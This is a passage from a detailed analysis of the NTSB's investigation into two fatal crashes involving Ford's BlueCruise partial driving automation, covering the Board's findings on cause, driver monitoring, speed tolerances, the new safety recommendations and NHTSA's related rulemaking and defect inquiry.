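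The Philadelphia car also failed to brake for a stationary vehicle, but the Board left this out of its statement of cause. The omission is odd because the Philadelphia car's data show the late detection, while the San Antonio car saved no sensor data. The NTSB does not explain the difference. It may have treated the late detection as partly a result of speed, since it found that the collision systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph. The San Antonio car was only about 5 mph over the limit.

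Neither statement of cause mentions the driver camera or federal oversight, although the Board criticized both in its findings. Leaving out the camera is defensible, because the records do not show that stricter alerts would have prevented either crash. But the statements contain less criticism of Ford than the full report does, and none of NHTSA.

### Which design faults could have mattered

The Board named four faults in how Ford implemented BlueCruise. It said the crashes "revealed" these faults, which does not mean that each one contributed to the crashes.

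| Fault | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers can switch off AEB while using BlueCruise | No effect, because AEB was on | No effect, because AEB was on |
| Intelligent ACC does not have to be on | Little or no effect at 5 mph over the limit | Could have mattered, depending on the tolerance |
| Intelligent ACC allows up to 20 mph over the limit | Little or no effect | Could have mattered if Intelligent ACC had been on |
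| Hands-free driving is allowed in work zones with reduced limits | Not relevant | Could have mattered |

Letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not explain either crash, but it is still a risk to other people because it removes a layer of protection just when the driver may be paying less attention.

In the Philadelphia statement, the Board bases its criticism of Ford on the two faults involving Intelligent ACC. The car did not record whether the function was on. The NTSB inferred that it was off because, even with the largest tolerance, it would have held the car to 65 mph where the limit was 45 mph.

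This inference assumes that the windshield camera had read the 45 mph signs. Ford told investigators that the car's map still gave the normal limit of 55 mph, so if the camera had missed the signs, Intelligent ACC could have been on and allowed 75 mph. The NTSB considers the signs too visible for the camera to have missed them. The car's earlier speed also supports the NTSB's conclusion. BlueCruise was on at 78 mph before the car reached the first 45 mph sign, which is too fast for Intelligent ACC even with a 55 mph limit, unless the driver was pressing the accelerator.

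Requiring Intelligent ACC would have made little difference if the driver had chosen the largest tolerance. The table compares the settings, assuming that the camera read the signs and that nobody braked. The last column shows the car's kinetic energy at each speed relative to its energy at 72.4 mph, the actual impact speed, calculated as the ratio of the squared speeds.

| Tolerance | Speed | Time to cover the 524-foot sight line | Energy compared with the actual crash |
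|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 65 mph | 5.5 seconds | 81% |
| 10 mph | 55 mph | 6.5 seconds | 58% |
| None | 45 mph | 7.9 seconds | 39% |

At 65 mph, an attentive driver would have had about half a second more than the 5.0 seconds available at 71 mph. The impact would still have been severe, particularly for two men who were not inside a closed car. To make a large difference, Ford would have had to both require Intelligent ACC and reduce the tolerance.

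Even with a lower speed tolerance, the driver could have pressed the accelerator or driven without BlueCruise. Ford's telematics show that she was already going 77 mph before she turned the system on, and BlueCruise then allowed her to keep speeding. The NTSB argues that Ford should not leave the choice of speed entirely to drivers, because few of them can judge how much harder it is for the car to detect a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night. That is a good argument for a lower tolerance, but it does not show that one would have stopped this driver from speeding.

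The work-zone fault is harder to assess. Ford could have made the car switch to the hands-required mode when the speed limit dropped. The Philadelphia driver would then probably have received a message to hold the wheel about 50 seconds before the crash. The San Antonio driver had twice obeyed that message within two seconds. But the Philadelphia driver's forearms were on the wheel when the camera photographed her, and the torque sensor might have registered their weight as hands on the wheel. The hands-required mode also allows higher speeds, so the switch alone would not have slowed the car. Because the map did not include the reduced limit, the car would have had to detect the work zone from its signs.

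None of the four faults explains much of the San Antonio crash. The more relevant weaknesses are the failure to detect the Honda and an alert timer that a 0.2-second look at the road could reset.

### What the Board praised

The Board also credited Ford with safeguards it had recommended to other manufacturers. In 2017 it asked six companies to prevent drivers from using partial automation on unsuitable roads, and to find a better way than steering-wheel torque to check whether drivers were engaged. Ford did not receive those recommendations because it did not yet make such systems, but BlueCruise's hands-free mode has both safeguards. That mode works only in Blue Zones and uses a camera to track the driver's gaze.

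The first fatal partial automation crash that the NTSB investigated, a 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, clearly showed the weakness of torque sensing. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the car detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds. A camera gives much more direct evidence of where a driver is looking, but the two Ford crashes show that it can still miss distraction.

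The NTSB calls the Blue Zone restriction beneficial because it does not depend on drivers obeying the manual. But it notes that the hands-required mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, and that some of these roads may be too demanding for the system. The restriction could not have prevented either crash, since both happened inside Blue Zones.

### Whether the drivers relied too much on BlueCruise

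Under the NTSB's definition, anyone who stops watching the road while BlueCruise is on is overrelying on it, whatever the reason. But the Board also made the stronger claim that the drivers' distraction stemmed from overreliance, which is true only if they would have paid more attention while driving manually.

The argument depends on three premises:

1. The driver was not paying proper attention to the road.
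2. An attentive driver could have begun to respond in time.
3. The driver was inattentive because the car was doing the driving.

The evidence for the first two premises is strong in the San Antonio crash. It is weaker in the Philadelphia crash, because the camera could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or a phone, and the NTSB's analysis of the time available assumes a driver going 45 mph. The third premise is the hardest to establish in both crashes.

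For San Antonio, the NTSB supports this conclusion with the driver's very short looks at the road, the two alerts and his understanding of the system. The alerts are the strongest evidence, because each one means he had looked away for at least five seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels about 550 feet in that time. A driver who looked away for that long while steering would risk drifting out of the lane, and BlueCruise removed most of that risk. His short looks at the road are weaker evidence, since people driving manually also glance back and forth between directions and the road.

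The timing of the alerts gives some reason for doubt. Ford's Telematic Two program covered about 25 minutes of the trip, and the only gaze alerts the NTSB describes came in the last 30 seconds. If there were no others, the driver may have been briefly absorbed in the directions instead of neglecting the road throughout. This is not strong evidence either, because BlueCruise was on for only part of the trip and he could have glanced away many times too briefly to trigger an alert.

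The NTSB inferred the driver's understanding of the system from his long use of the car and from what he told Ford after the crash. Drivers can become complacent after long use, but someone who understands the system's limits also has a reason to keep watching.

A comparison with how the San Antonio driver behaved when driving manually would be better evidence, but the car's camera module saves data only while BlueCruise is on. The NTSB did not interview either driver, so investigators could not ask what either driver had expected the car to do. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had been paying attention, and nothing in the published accounts of his conversations shows that he expected BlueCruise to stop for the Honda.

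The Philadelphia driver may also have looked away from the road when she wasn't using BlueCruise. Between 113 and 106 seconds before the crash, when the system was off or waiting for her to activate it, Telematic Two logged her gaze as off-road three times while the car was going 77 mph. The NTSB lists these readings but does not discuss them. They may be weak evidence of inattention, because a look through a side window counts as off-road and because Ford designed the program to record monitoring while BlueCruise is in use.

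Alcohol could also explain why she failed to respond. According to the NTSB, 12,429 people died in 2023 in US crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver. Most of those drivers were presumably not using partial automation, and people also use phones while driving manually. Even without BlueCruise, a drunk driver holding a phone at 72 mph could easily have hit the Elantra.

The NTSB bases its finding of overreliance in the Philadelphia crash on the earlier alert and on how the driver held her phone, although it has no direct evidence that she was trying to avoid alerts. In its analysis, the agency attributes her disengagement only "at least partially" to overreliance and complacency. The Board dropped that qualification from its statement of cause.

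In both crashes, the lack of braking or steering shows that the driver did not respond, but it does little to explain why. A driver who trusts the car, one who is reading a screen and one who is drunk may all fail to respond in the same way.

Studies of other drivers have found that people tend to look away from the road more when using partial automation, which makes the Board's conclusion more plausible. These studies and the San Antonio driver's long looks away make overreliance a likely explanation for that crash, though ordinary distraction remains possible. In Philadelphia, overreliance may have contributed, but alcohol, phone use and speed are enough to explain the crash.

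### Ford, safety researchers and the regulators

In its response to the Board, Ford emphasized that alcohol had impaired one of the two drivers, according to Shepardson. It also promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". The point about alcohol is correct and important for the Philadelphia crash, but it does not apply to San Antonio, where police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated.

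*Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, from the website CarComplaints, reports that Ford has repeatedly said BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system. Ford says its systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle." The owner's manual gives drivers the same responsibility. Less than half a minute before crashing, each driver had received an alert to look at the road.

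Safety researchers accept that the driver has this duty but argue that a carmaker must also plan for drivers who neglect it. If experiments and recordings show that many drivers look away when a car steers itself, their inattention is foreseeable. A design that ignores it would be what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse of automation. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to help develop standards for driver monitoring that would "account for foreseeable misuse of the automation." The NTSB also argues that warnings and instructions have limited effect, so designs that keep drivers involved are better.

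Ford evidently expected some drivers to stop watching the road, because it installed a camera to detect this. The dispute is therefore about how much protection it should have provided. The researchers' argument is strongest for the San Antonio crash, where the driver was looking at a screen that Ford had built into the car. Ford could easily have foreseen that and could have programmed the camera's software to count repeated glances. Carmakers can also foresee that some people will drive drunk, but preventing it requires more than a better alert timer. The driver could foresee the danger too, and is not excused because Ford could.

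Board members put much of the responsibility on NHTSA. Shepardson reported that one member, Thomas Chapman, accused the agency of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance systems. Homendy said insufficient federal oversight was leading to "catastrophic outcomes", and objected that a car with no collision-prevention technology can still earn five stars in the government's safety ratings.

These criticisms identify real gaps in regulation, but it is harder to show that the gaps caused these two crashes. For example, NHTSA failed to issue a rule on technology to prevent impaired driving. Congress had set a deadline of November 2024, eight months after the Philadelphia crash, so a rule issued on the deadline would have come too late. A standard for partial automation might have led Ford to design BlueCruise differently, but only if NHTSA had adopted it before Ford built the cars.

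In response, NHTSA told Shepardson that it had three pending investigations into BlueCruise and would review the Board's recommendations. The investigations could lead to a recall, but investigating one manufacturer does not address the complaint that no federal performance standard covers other manufacturers.

Homendy also said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, Shepardson reported. If so, Ford cannot dismiss the Board's criticism as applying only to outdated software. The claim is hard to assess because the investigation focused on version 1.0 and the NTSB's analysis describes no test of the update.

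### Criminal and civil cases

The Philadelphia driver turned herself in on September 3, 2024, to face homicide and other charges, according to the Associated Press's *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E* (2024). Her lawyer said Pennsylvania law requires a court to find that her intoxication caused the deaths. The case was still pending in March 2026, according to TechCrunch.

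The Board's evidence could support either side on whether alcohol caused the deaths. The driver's estimated alcohol level was roughly twice the legal limit, which makes impairment a likely reason for her failure to respond. But if the Genesis hid the stopped cars until about two seconds before the crash, a sober driver at the same speed probably could not have avoided them either. The defense could argue from this that alcohol did not cause the deaths, although that argument would draw attention to her speed. The Board's statement of probable cause does not settle the question, because a court has to apply a legal test of causation.

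The Associated Press also reported that the Ford hit a vehicle on the shoulder. The NTSB's later reconstruction puts the Elantra in the left lane, with one rear tire close to the shoulder line. This matters when judging BlueCruise because a car would normally have to leave its lane to hit a vehicle on the shoulder, and the Ford stayed in its lane.

San Antonio police apparently did not arrest the Ford driver. The NTSB notes that officers there file a field sobriety test report only when they make an arrest, and investigators had to rely on body-camera video of his test. The agency mentions no charges against him.

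Neither the NTSB's report nor the Reuters and CNN accounts of the Board's meeting mention a civil suit over the two crashes. A 2025 verdict against Tesla shows what a carmaker can face in such a suit: $243 million in a Florida case over its Autopilot system. Electrek's *Tesla sued over fatal crash in Texas home that killed 76-year-old woman* reports that a newer suit also argues that Tesla's driver assistance is defectively designed. The Florida verdict does not show that a similar claim against Ford would succeed, because BlueCruise has different safeguards, which a court would have to examine on their own evidence.

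## What the Board asked for and what has been done

The Board named the drivers first in both statements of cause, but it addressed all six of its new recommendations, H-26-1 to H-26-6, to Ford and the federal government.

| Number | Who must act | What the Board wants | Weakness behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Guidelines for designing partial automation | Each carmaker sets its own rules |
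| H-26-2 | NHTSA | A requirement that new cars notify their makers of reportable crashes | Ford learned of the crashes weeks late |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | A requirement that event data recorders store data on partial automation | Police could not tell whether BlueCruise was on |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | A requirement for more effective driver monitoring | No US standard exists |
| H-26-5 | Ford | More effective driver monitoring in new vehicles | Ford's system missed short glances and phone use |
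| H-26-6 | Ford | Emergency braking always on with BlueCruise, and tighter speed tolerances, in new vehicles | Drivers could switch off braking and cruise far above the limit |

### What Ford would have to change

For driver monitoring (H-26-5), the Board asks Ford to warn drivers whose short distractions add up over time, and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. It also wants alerts timed to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. The Board sets no figures, so Ford could copy Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds in 30 or choose a much looser one, and still say it had done what the Board asked.

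Counting glances is mainly a software change, because the camera already logs where the driver is looking. Recognizing a phone may take new hardware, since the NTSB found that the camera cannot see an obstruction between the top of the steering wheel and the windshield.

In H-26-6, the Board asks Ford to keep automatic emergency braking (AEB) on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to give Intelligent ACC "appropriate speed tolerances". The Board had faulted Ford for leaving Intelligent ACC optional, but the recommendation does not clearly require it to be on. Ford could meet the literal wording by reducing the tolerance and leaving the feature optional, and a driver could still go 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The wording is probably imprecise, because in H-26-1 the Board lists speed assistance among the systems that should operate together with partial automation.

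The Board also criticized hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits, but it does not ask Ford to stop allowing it. It only asks Ford to consider "traffic and highway complexity" when setting the tolerances. It also does not ask Ford to change the 65 mph restriction on adaptive cruise control (ACC) or to explain it in the owner's manual. According to the NTSB, Euro NCAP's current protocol tests ACC approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph. The existence of these tests doesn't show how many cars can pass them, but a car with Ford's restriction would presumably do badly in the fastest ones.

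Both recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so Ford could follow them without changing any of the Mach-Es already on the road. If phone detection needs a different camera, there is a practical reason to limit it to new vehicles. There is less reason to limit the other changes, which look like software changes. Carmakers can add safeguards to cars they have already sold. Shepardson notes that Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot.

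### What the government would have to do

Under H-26-2, a car with partial automation would notify its maker of any crash that meets the criteria in NHTSA's Standing General Order. The necessary technology is already common. Consumer Reports, cited by the NTSB, counted 16 carmakers that include automatic crash notification free, usually for five years, on at least some 2024 models. The European Union has required such systems in new cars since 2018. They are designed to summon help, but could use the same connection to send the manufacturer a record that an airbag had deployed and whether partial automation was on.

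Such a system would still miss some reportable crashes. A car can record that its airbags deployed, but not that a cyclist it struck at low speed later went to a hospital. NHTSA would also have to decide whether owners could opt out, as Ford owners can now, because each opt-out would leave a gap in the data. The recommendation depends on a temporary order, which ends in April 2028 unless NHTSA makes it permanent.

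For crash recorders (H-26-3), the Board lists the minimum that every new car with partial automation should store:

- whether the system was available
- whether it was on, or had refused to turn on
- what alerts the driver got
- any faults in the automation, the collision systems or the driver monitoring

The recorder is a good place for these data because police can already read it, as they did in San Antonio.

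The list does not include what the sensors had detected, which is the main thing investigators still don't know about the San Antonio crash. The length of the recording also matters. The two drivers got three known alerts to look at the road, at 29 and 8 seconds before the San Antonio crash and 26 seconds before the Philadelphia crash. If NHTSA's new 20-second recording time had applied to alerts, a recorder would have stored only one of them. A 30-second recording, which the European Union requires for the status of safety systems, would have included all three.

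In H-26-4, the Board asked NHTSA to require of every manufacturer what it asked of Ford in H-26-5. H-26-4 is the more important of the two if other carmakers' systems have similar weaknesses, and the IIHS gave no system a good rating for driver monitoring. But NHTSA can't enforce phrases like "a prolonged period of time", so it would have to choose numbers and write a repeatable test.

The Board asked the Department of Transportation to write voluntary guidelines for manufacturers (H-26-1). It wants them to cover which safety systems must run alongside the automation, how a design can keep drivers involved, how to reduce complacency and misuse, and how fast the automation should be allowed to go. The Board addressed the recommendation to the department rather than NHTSA because the department oversees other programs on vehicle automation, including a center that Congress created to assess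 the safety of automated technologies.

Guidelines are a modest request. Shepardson reported that the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at the March meeting that "in a perfect world" NHTSA would set minimum performance standards. The NTSB argues that voluntary guidance can still work, citing NHTSA's 2013 guidelines on distraction from in-car screens, which it says the industry came to accept as a reference. The department could also issue guidelines much sooner than NHTSA could finish a rule.

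The guideline on speed could have the largest effect. The NTSB calls the 113 mph ceiling in BlueCruise's hands-required mode "clearly excessive" because it exceeds the 90 mph at which the new federal braking standard stops applying. But the Board asks for limits based on what the whole system can do, and a strict reading would also affect the 80 mph hands-free ceiling. If Ford is right that current systems are unlikely to brake for a stationary vehicle at 75 mph at night, hands-free driving in those conditions is hard to justify except by relying on the driver to see the vehicle.

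The department has published four versions of its policy on automated vehicles since 2016, all covering only Level 3 and above. When the Board voted, the Trump administration was working on a national framework for autonomous vehicles, as Noble reported for the *Detroit News*. A framework limited to cars that drive themselves would again leave out systems like BlueCruise.

### Ten years of earlier recommendations

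The Board had asked for much of this before, first after the 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, and again after a 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California. According to the NTSB, inattention stemming from overreliance was part of the probable cause in each of its earlier partial automation cases, which also include crashes in Culver City, California, and Delray Beach, Florida.

After Williston, the Board asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need about automation in a crash. It asked NHTSA to then use that definition as a benchmark for what new cars record. The Board also wanted manufacturers to report crashes, and the miles people drove with the automation on, in a standard format. By 2020 the Board considered that neither agency had taken appropriate action, and it rated their responses unacceptable.

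In 2022, NHTSA proposed changes to the crash recorder rules. The NTSB told the agency that the proposal was too narrow given how fast partial automation was spreading, but the final version added nothing about automation.

In its Mountain View recommendations, the Board asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring together, and asked NHTSA to then require monitoring that met them. NHTSA had liaisons on two SAE committees and continued its own research, but the two organizations never worked on the standards together, and SAE never replied to the Board.

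In its report on the Ford crashes, the Board closed these six recommendations.

| Number | Recipient | Request | Rating at closure | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation | Define the crash data needed | Unacceptable | H-26-3 |
| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Have new cars record those data | Unacceptable | H-26-3 |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Require reports of crashes and miles | Unacceptable | H-26-3 |
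| H-20-3 | NHTSA | Develop monitoring standards with SAE | Acceptable | H-26-4 |
| H-20-4 | NHTSA | Require monitoring that meets them | Acceptable | H-26-4 |
| H-20-7 | SAE International | Develop monitoring standards with NHTSA | Unacceptable, no response | None |

The Board closed these recommendations even where the work was unfinished. It rated NHTSA's action on driver monitoring acceptable because the agency was continuing its research, although that research had not produced a standard. It replaced the recommendations on crash data because it wanted "a new approach" after years of inaction. It issued H-26-3 with the status "Open—Unacceptable Response", before NHTSA could have replied to the new wording.

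Both sets of earlier requests had two stages, so NHTSA could wait for the department to define the data, or for SAE to help with the standards, before requiring anything of carmakers. The Board removed this weakness in H-26-3 and H-26-4 by listing the minimum contents itself and asking NHTSA to go straight to a requirement.

But the replacement also drops H-17-40's useful call for manufacturers to report the miles people drive with automation on. NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't collect that mileage, and none of the six new recommendations mentions it.

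Some of the Board's other requests have had more success. In 2017 it asked six carmakers to find a better way to monitor drivers than measuring steering-wheel torque, and it now rates five of their responses acceptable and one unacceptable. It also rates NHTSA's response acceptable on a Mountain View recommendation to evaluate Tesla's Autopilot for defects. Both recommendations remain open.

### The overdue rule on drunk driving

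The Board also repeated a 2022 recommendation, H-22-22, to address drunk driving, which none of the six new recommendations would prevent. It asked NHTSA to require every new vehicle to have a system that detects alcohol impairment and prevents or limits driving. The system could measure alcohol directly, without the driver having to do anything, use a camera to recognize signs of impairment, or do both. The Board first made the recommendation after a head-on crash in Avenal, California, in which a drunk driver going more than 90 mph crossed the center line and hit a pickup truck. Nine people died, seven of them children.

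Congress had already ordered something similar. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021 gave the Department of Transportation three years to issue a final rule requiring impaired-driving technology in new passenger vehicles. NHTSA, which is writing the rule for the department, missed that deadline. The NTSB recounts what it did instead:

- In February 2023, it told the NTSB that it was preparing an advance notice, a request for comments that precedes a proposed rule. It gave no timetable, so the NTSB rated its response unacceptable that November.
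- In January 2024, it published the notice, asking how it could set minimum performance requirements and test whether a car met them. It received more than 18,000 comments.
- In the spring 2025 federal regulatory agenda, it projected that it would finish analyzing the comments by November 2026. It gave no date for a proposed rule or a final one.

On that schedule, NHTSA would finish reading the comments two years after the deadline for the finished rule.

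The disagreement is partly about how good the technology has to be. The NTSB urged NHTSA to deploy available technology, such as touch and breath sensors, and to encourage its use through car ratings, instead of pursuing standards that might be unachievable. It also suggested using lane keeping, emergency braking and cruise control to reduce the danger once a car detects that its driver is impaired. But a mandatory system would check every driver on every trip, so even a small error rate would stop many sober people from driving. This gives NHTSA a good reason to want a reliable test, but it does not explain the lack of a timetable.

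The rule is relevant to both crashes because the Philadelphia driver and the driver of the stopped Honda in San Antonio were both drunk. A system that prevented drunk driving might have kept the Honda off the highway. But the Honda was 25 years old, and a requirement for new cars would take decades to cover all cars on the road.

### NHTSA's investigation of BlueCruise

NHTSA's inquiry into the Mach-E could lead to a recall, the most direct way for the government to change cars that people already own. The inquiry has had two stages so far.

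| | Preliminary evaluation (PE24012) | Engineering analysis (EA25001) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | April 25, 2024 | January 17, 2025 |
| Mach-Es covered | 130,050 | 129,222 |
| Mach-E crashes cited | 2 | 4 |
| Main subject | How BlueCruise drives and monitors the driver | Its limits, and whether drivers can respond when it reaches them |

NHTSA cited only the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes when it opened the inquiry. It then searched Ford's records, owners' complaints and its own crash-reporting database for all Ford vehicles with partial automation, and found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. In six of the crashes, the front of the Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Four involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and the other two involved Ford models with only the hands-on Lane Centering Assist.

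Those two crashes suggest that the weakness is not specific to hands-free driving. Both systems use the same kind of cruise control, with radar and a camera, and NHTSA describes the same high-speed restriction for both. In some of the reports without a crash, owners said emergency braking had intervened when ACC had not slowed for the vehicle ahead, so the backup sometimes works. NHTSA's summary does not include how often this happened or at what speeds.

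In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), the letter it sent Ford that June, the agency extended the inquiry to 2025 Mach-Es. It also asked about every other Ford and Lincoln model with any version of BlueCruise. Among other things, it wanted to know:

- how many miles people had driven with each version on
- how darkness, tail lights, hazard lights and closing speed affect the car's response to something in its lane
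- why Ford restricted braking at certain speeds, and what alternatives it had considered
- what the system does in a construction zone, or when the set speed is too high for the road
- how well owners' expectations match what the system can do
- which kinds of misuse Ford had considered, and what it had done about them

Ford's answers could settle several questions that the NTSB's investigation left open. The mileage figures, for example, would make it possible to calculate a separate crash rate for version 1.0, if Ford knew about all the crashes.

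In its letter, NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure "to avoid or mitigate a crash" with something in front of the car. Ford can reply that its system has known limits and that the driver is responsible for compensating for them. To call this a defect, NHTSA would have to decide that the limits pose an unreasonable risk given how people actually use the system. That is presumably why it asked so many questions about drivers' expectations and behavior as well as about sensors.

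The engineering analysis is one of the three BlueCruise investigations that NHTSA said were pending in March 2026. Neither Shepardson's article nor NHTSA's documents on the analysis identify the other two. As far as news coverage shows, NHTSA had not announced a BlueCruise recall or closed the analysis by early December 2026.

### Ford's answer and the later versions

Before the Board met, Ford said that BlueCruise was "designed in accordance with industry standards for partial autonomy" (Carrier Management, 2026). That may be accurate, but it doesn't address the Board's criticism. SAE's standard defines what a Level 2 system is and what the driver must do. It gave no guidance on how soon an alert should come, because SAE and NHTSA never developed the monitoring standards that the Board had requested. The NTSB found that no comprehensive guidelines or industry best practices exist for building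 these systems safely.

Shepardson reported that after the vote, Ford promised only to consider the recommendations and NHTSA promised only to review them. No formal reply from Ford to the Board appears to be public.

Ford has updated BlueCruise since it built the two cars. The NTSB describes the version in the cars as the most recent at the time of the crashes, so the owners had apparently not missed an update. Homendy said the updated version would not have prevented the crashes, but that statement is not among the Board's 20 findings, and Shepardson did not report which version she meant or how investigators reached that conclusion.

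Some indirect evidence supports what she said. In January 2025, NHTSA described the restriction on ACC as a feature of Ford's partial automation generally, not of version 1.0 specifically. The Board also asked Ford to change the monitoring and speed settings in its new vehicles, which would make little sense if Ford had already done so. But none of this shows how an updated car would perform in the same conditions. A closed-track test at night and at 75 mph would be much better evidence.

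The best-known improvement in the later software is that it runs for longer without interruption, but this may also make drivers complacent. The Board's request for better driver monitoring is therefore more urgent.

The second generation of BlueCruise will still need supervision, but Noble reported that carmakers are continuing to develop systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road. Because a driver using such a system might not notice a stationary vehicle, the car would have to detect it without the driver's help, at highway speed and in the dark.
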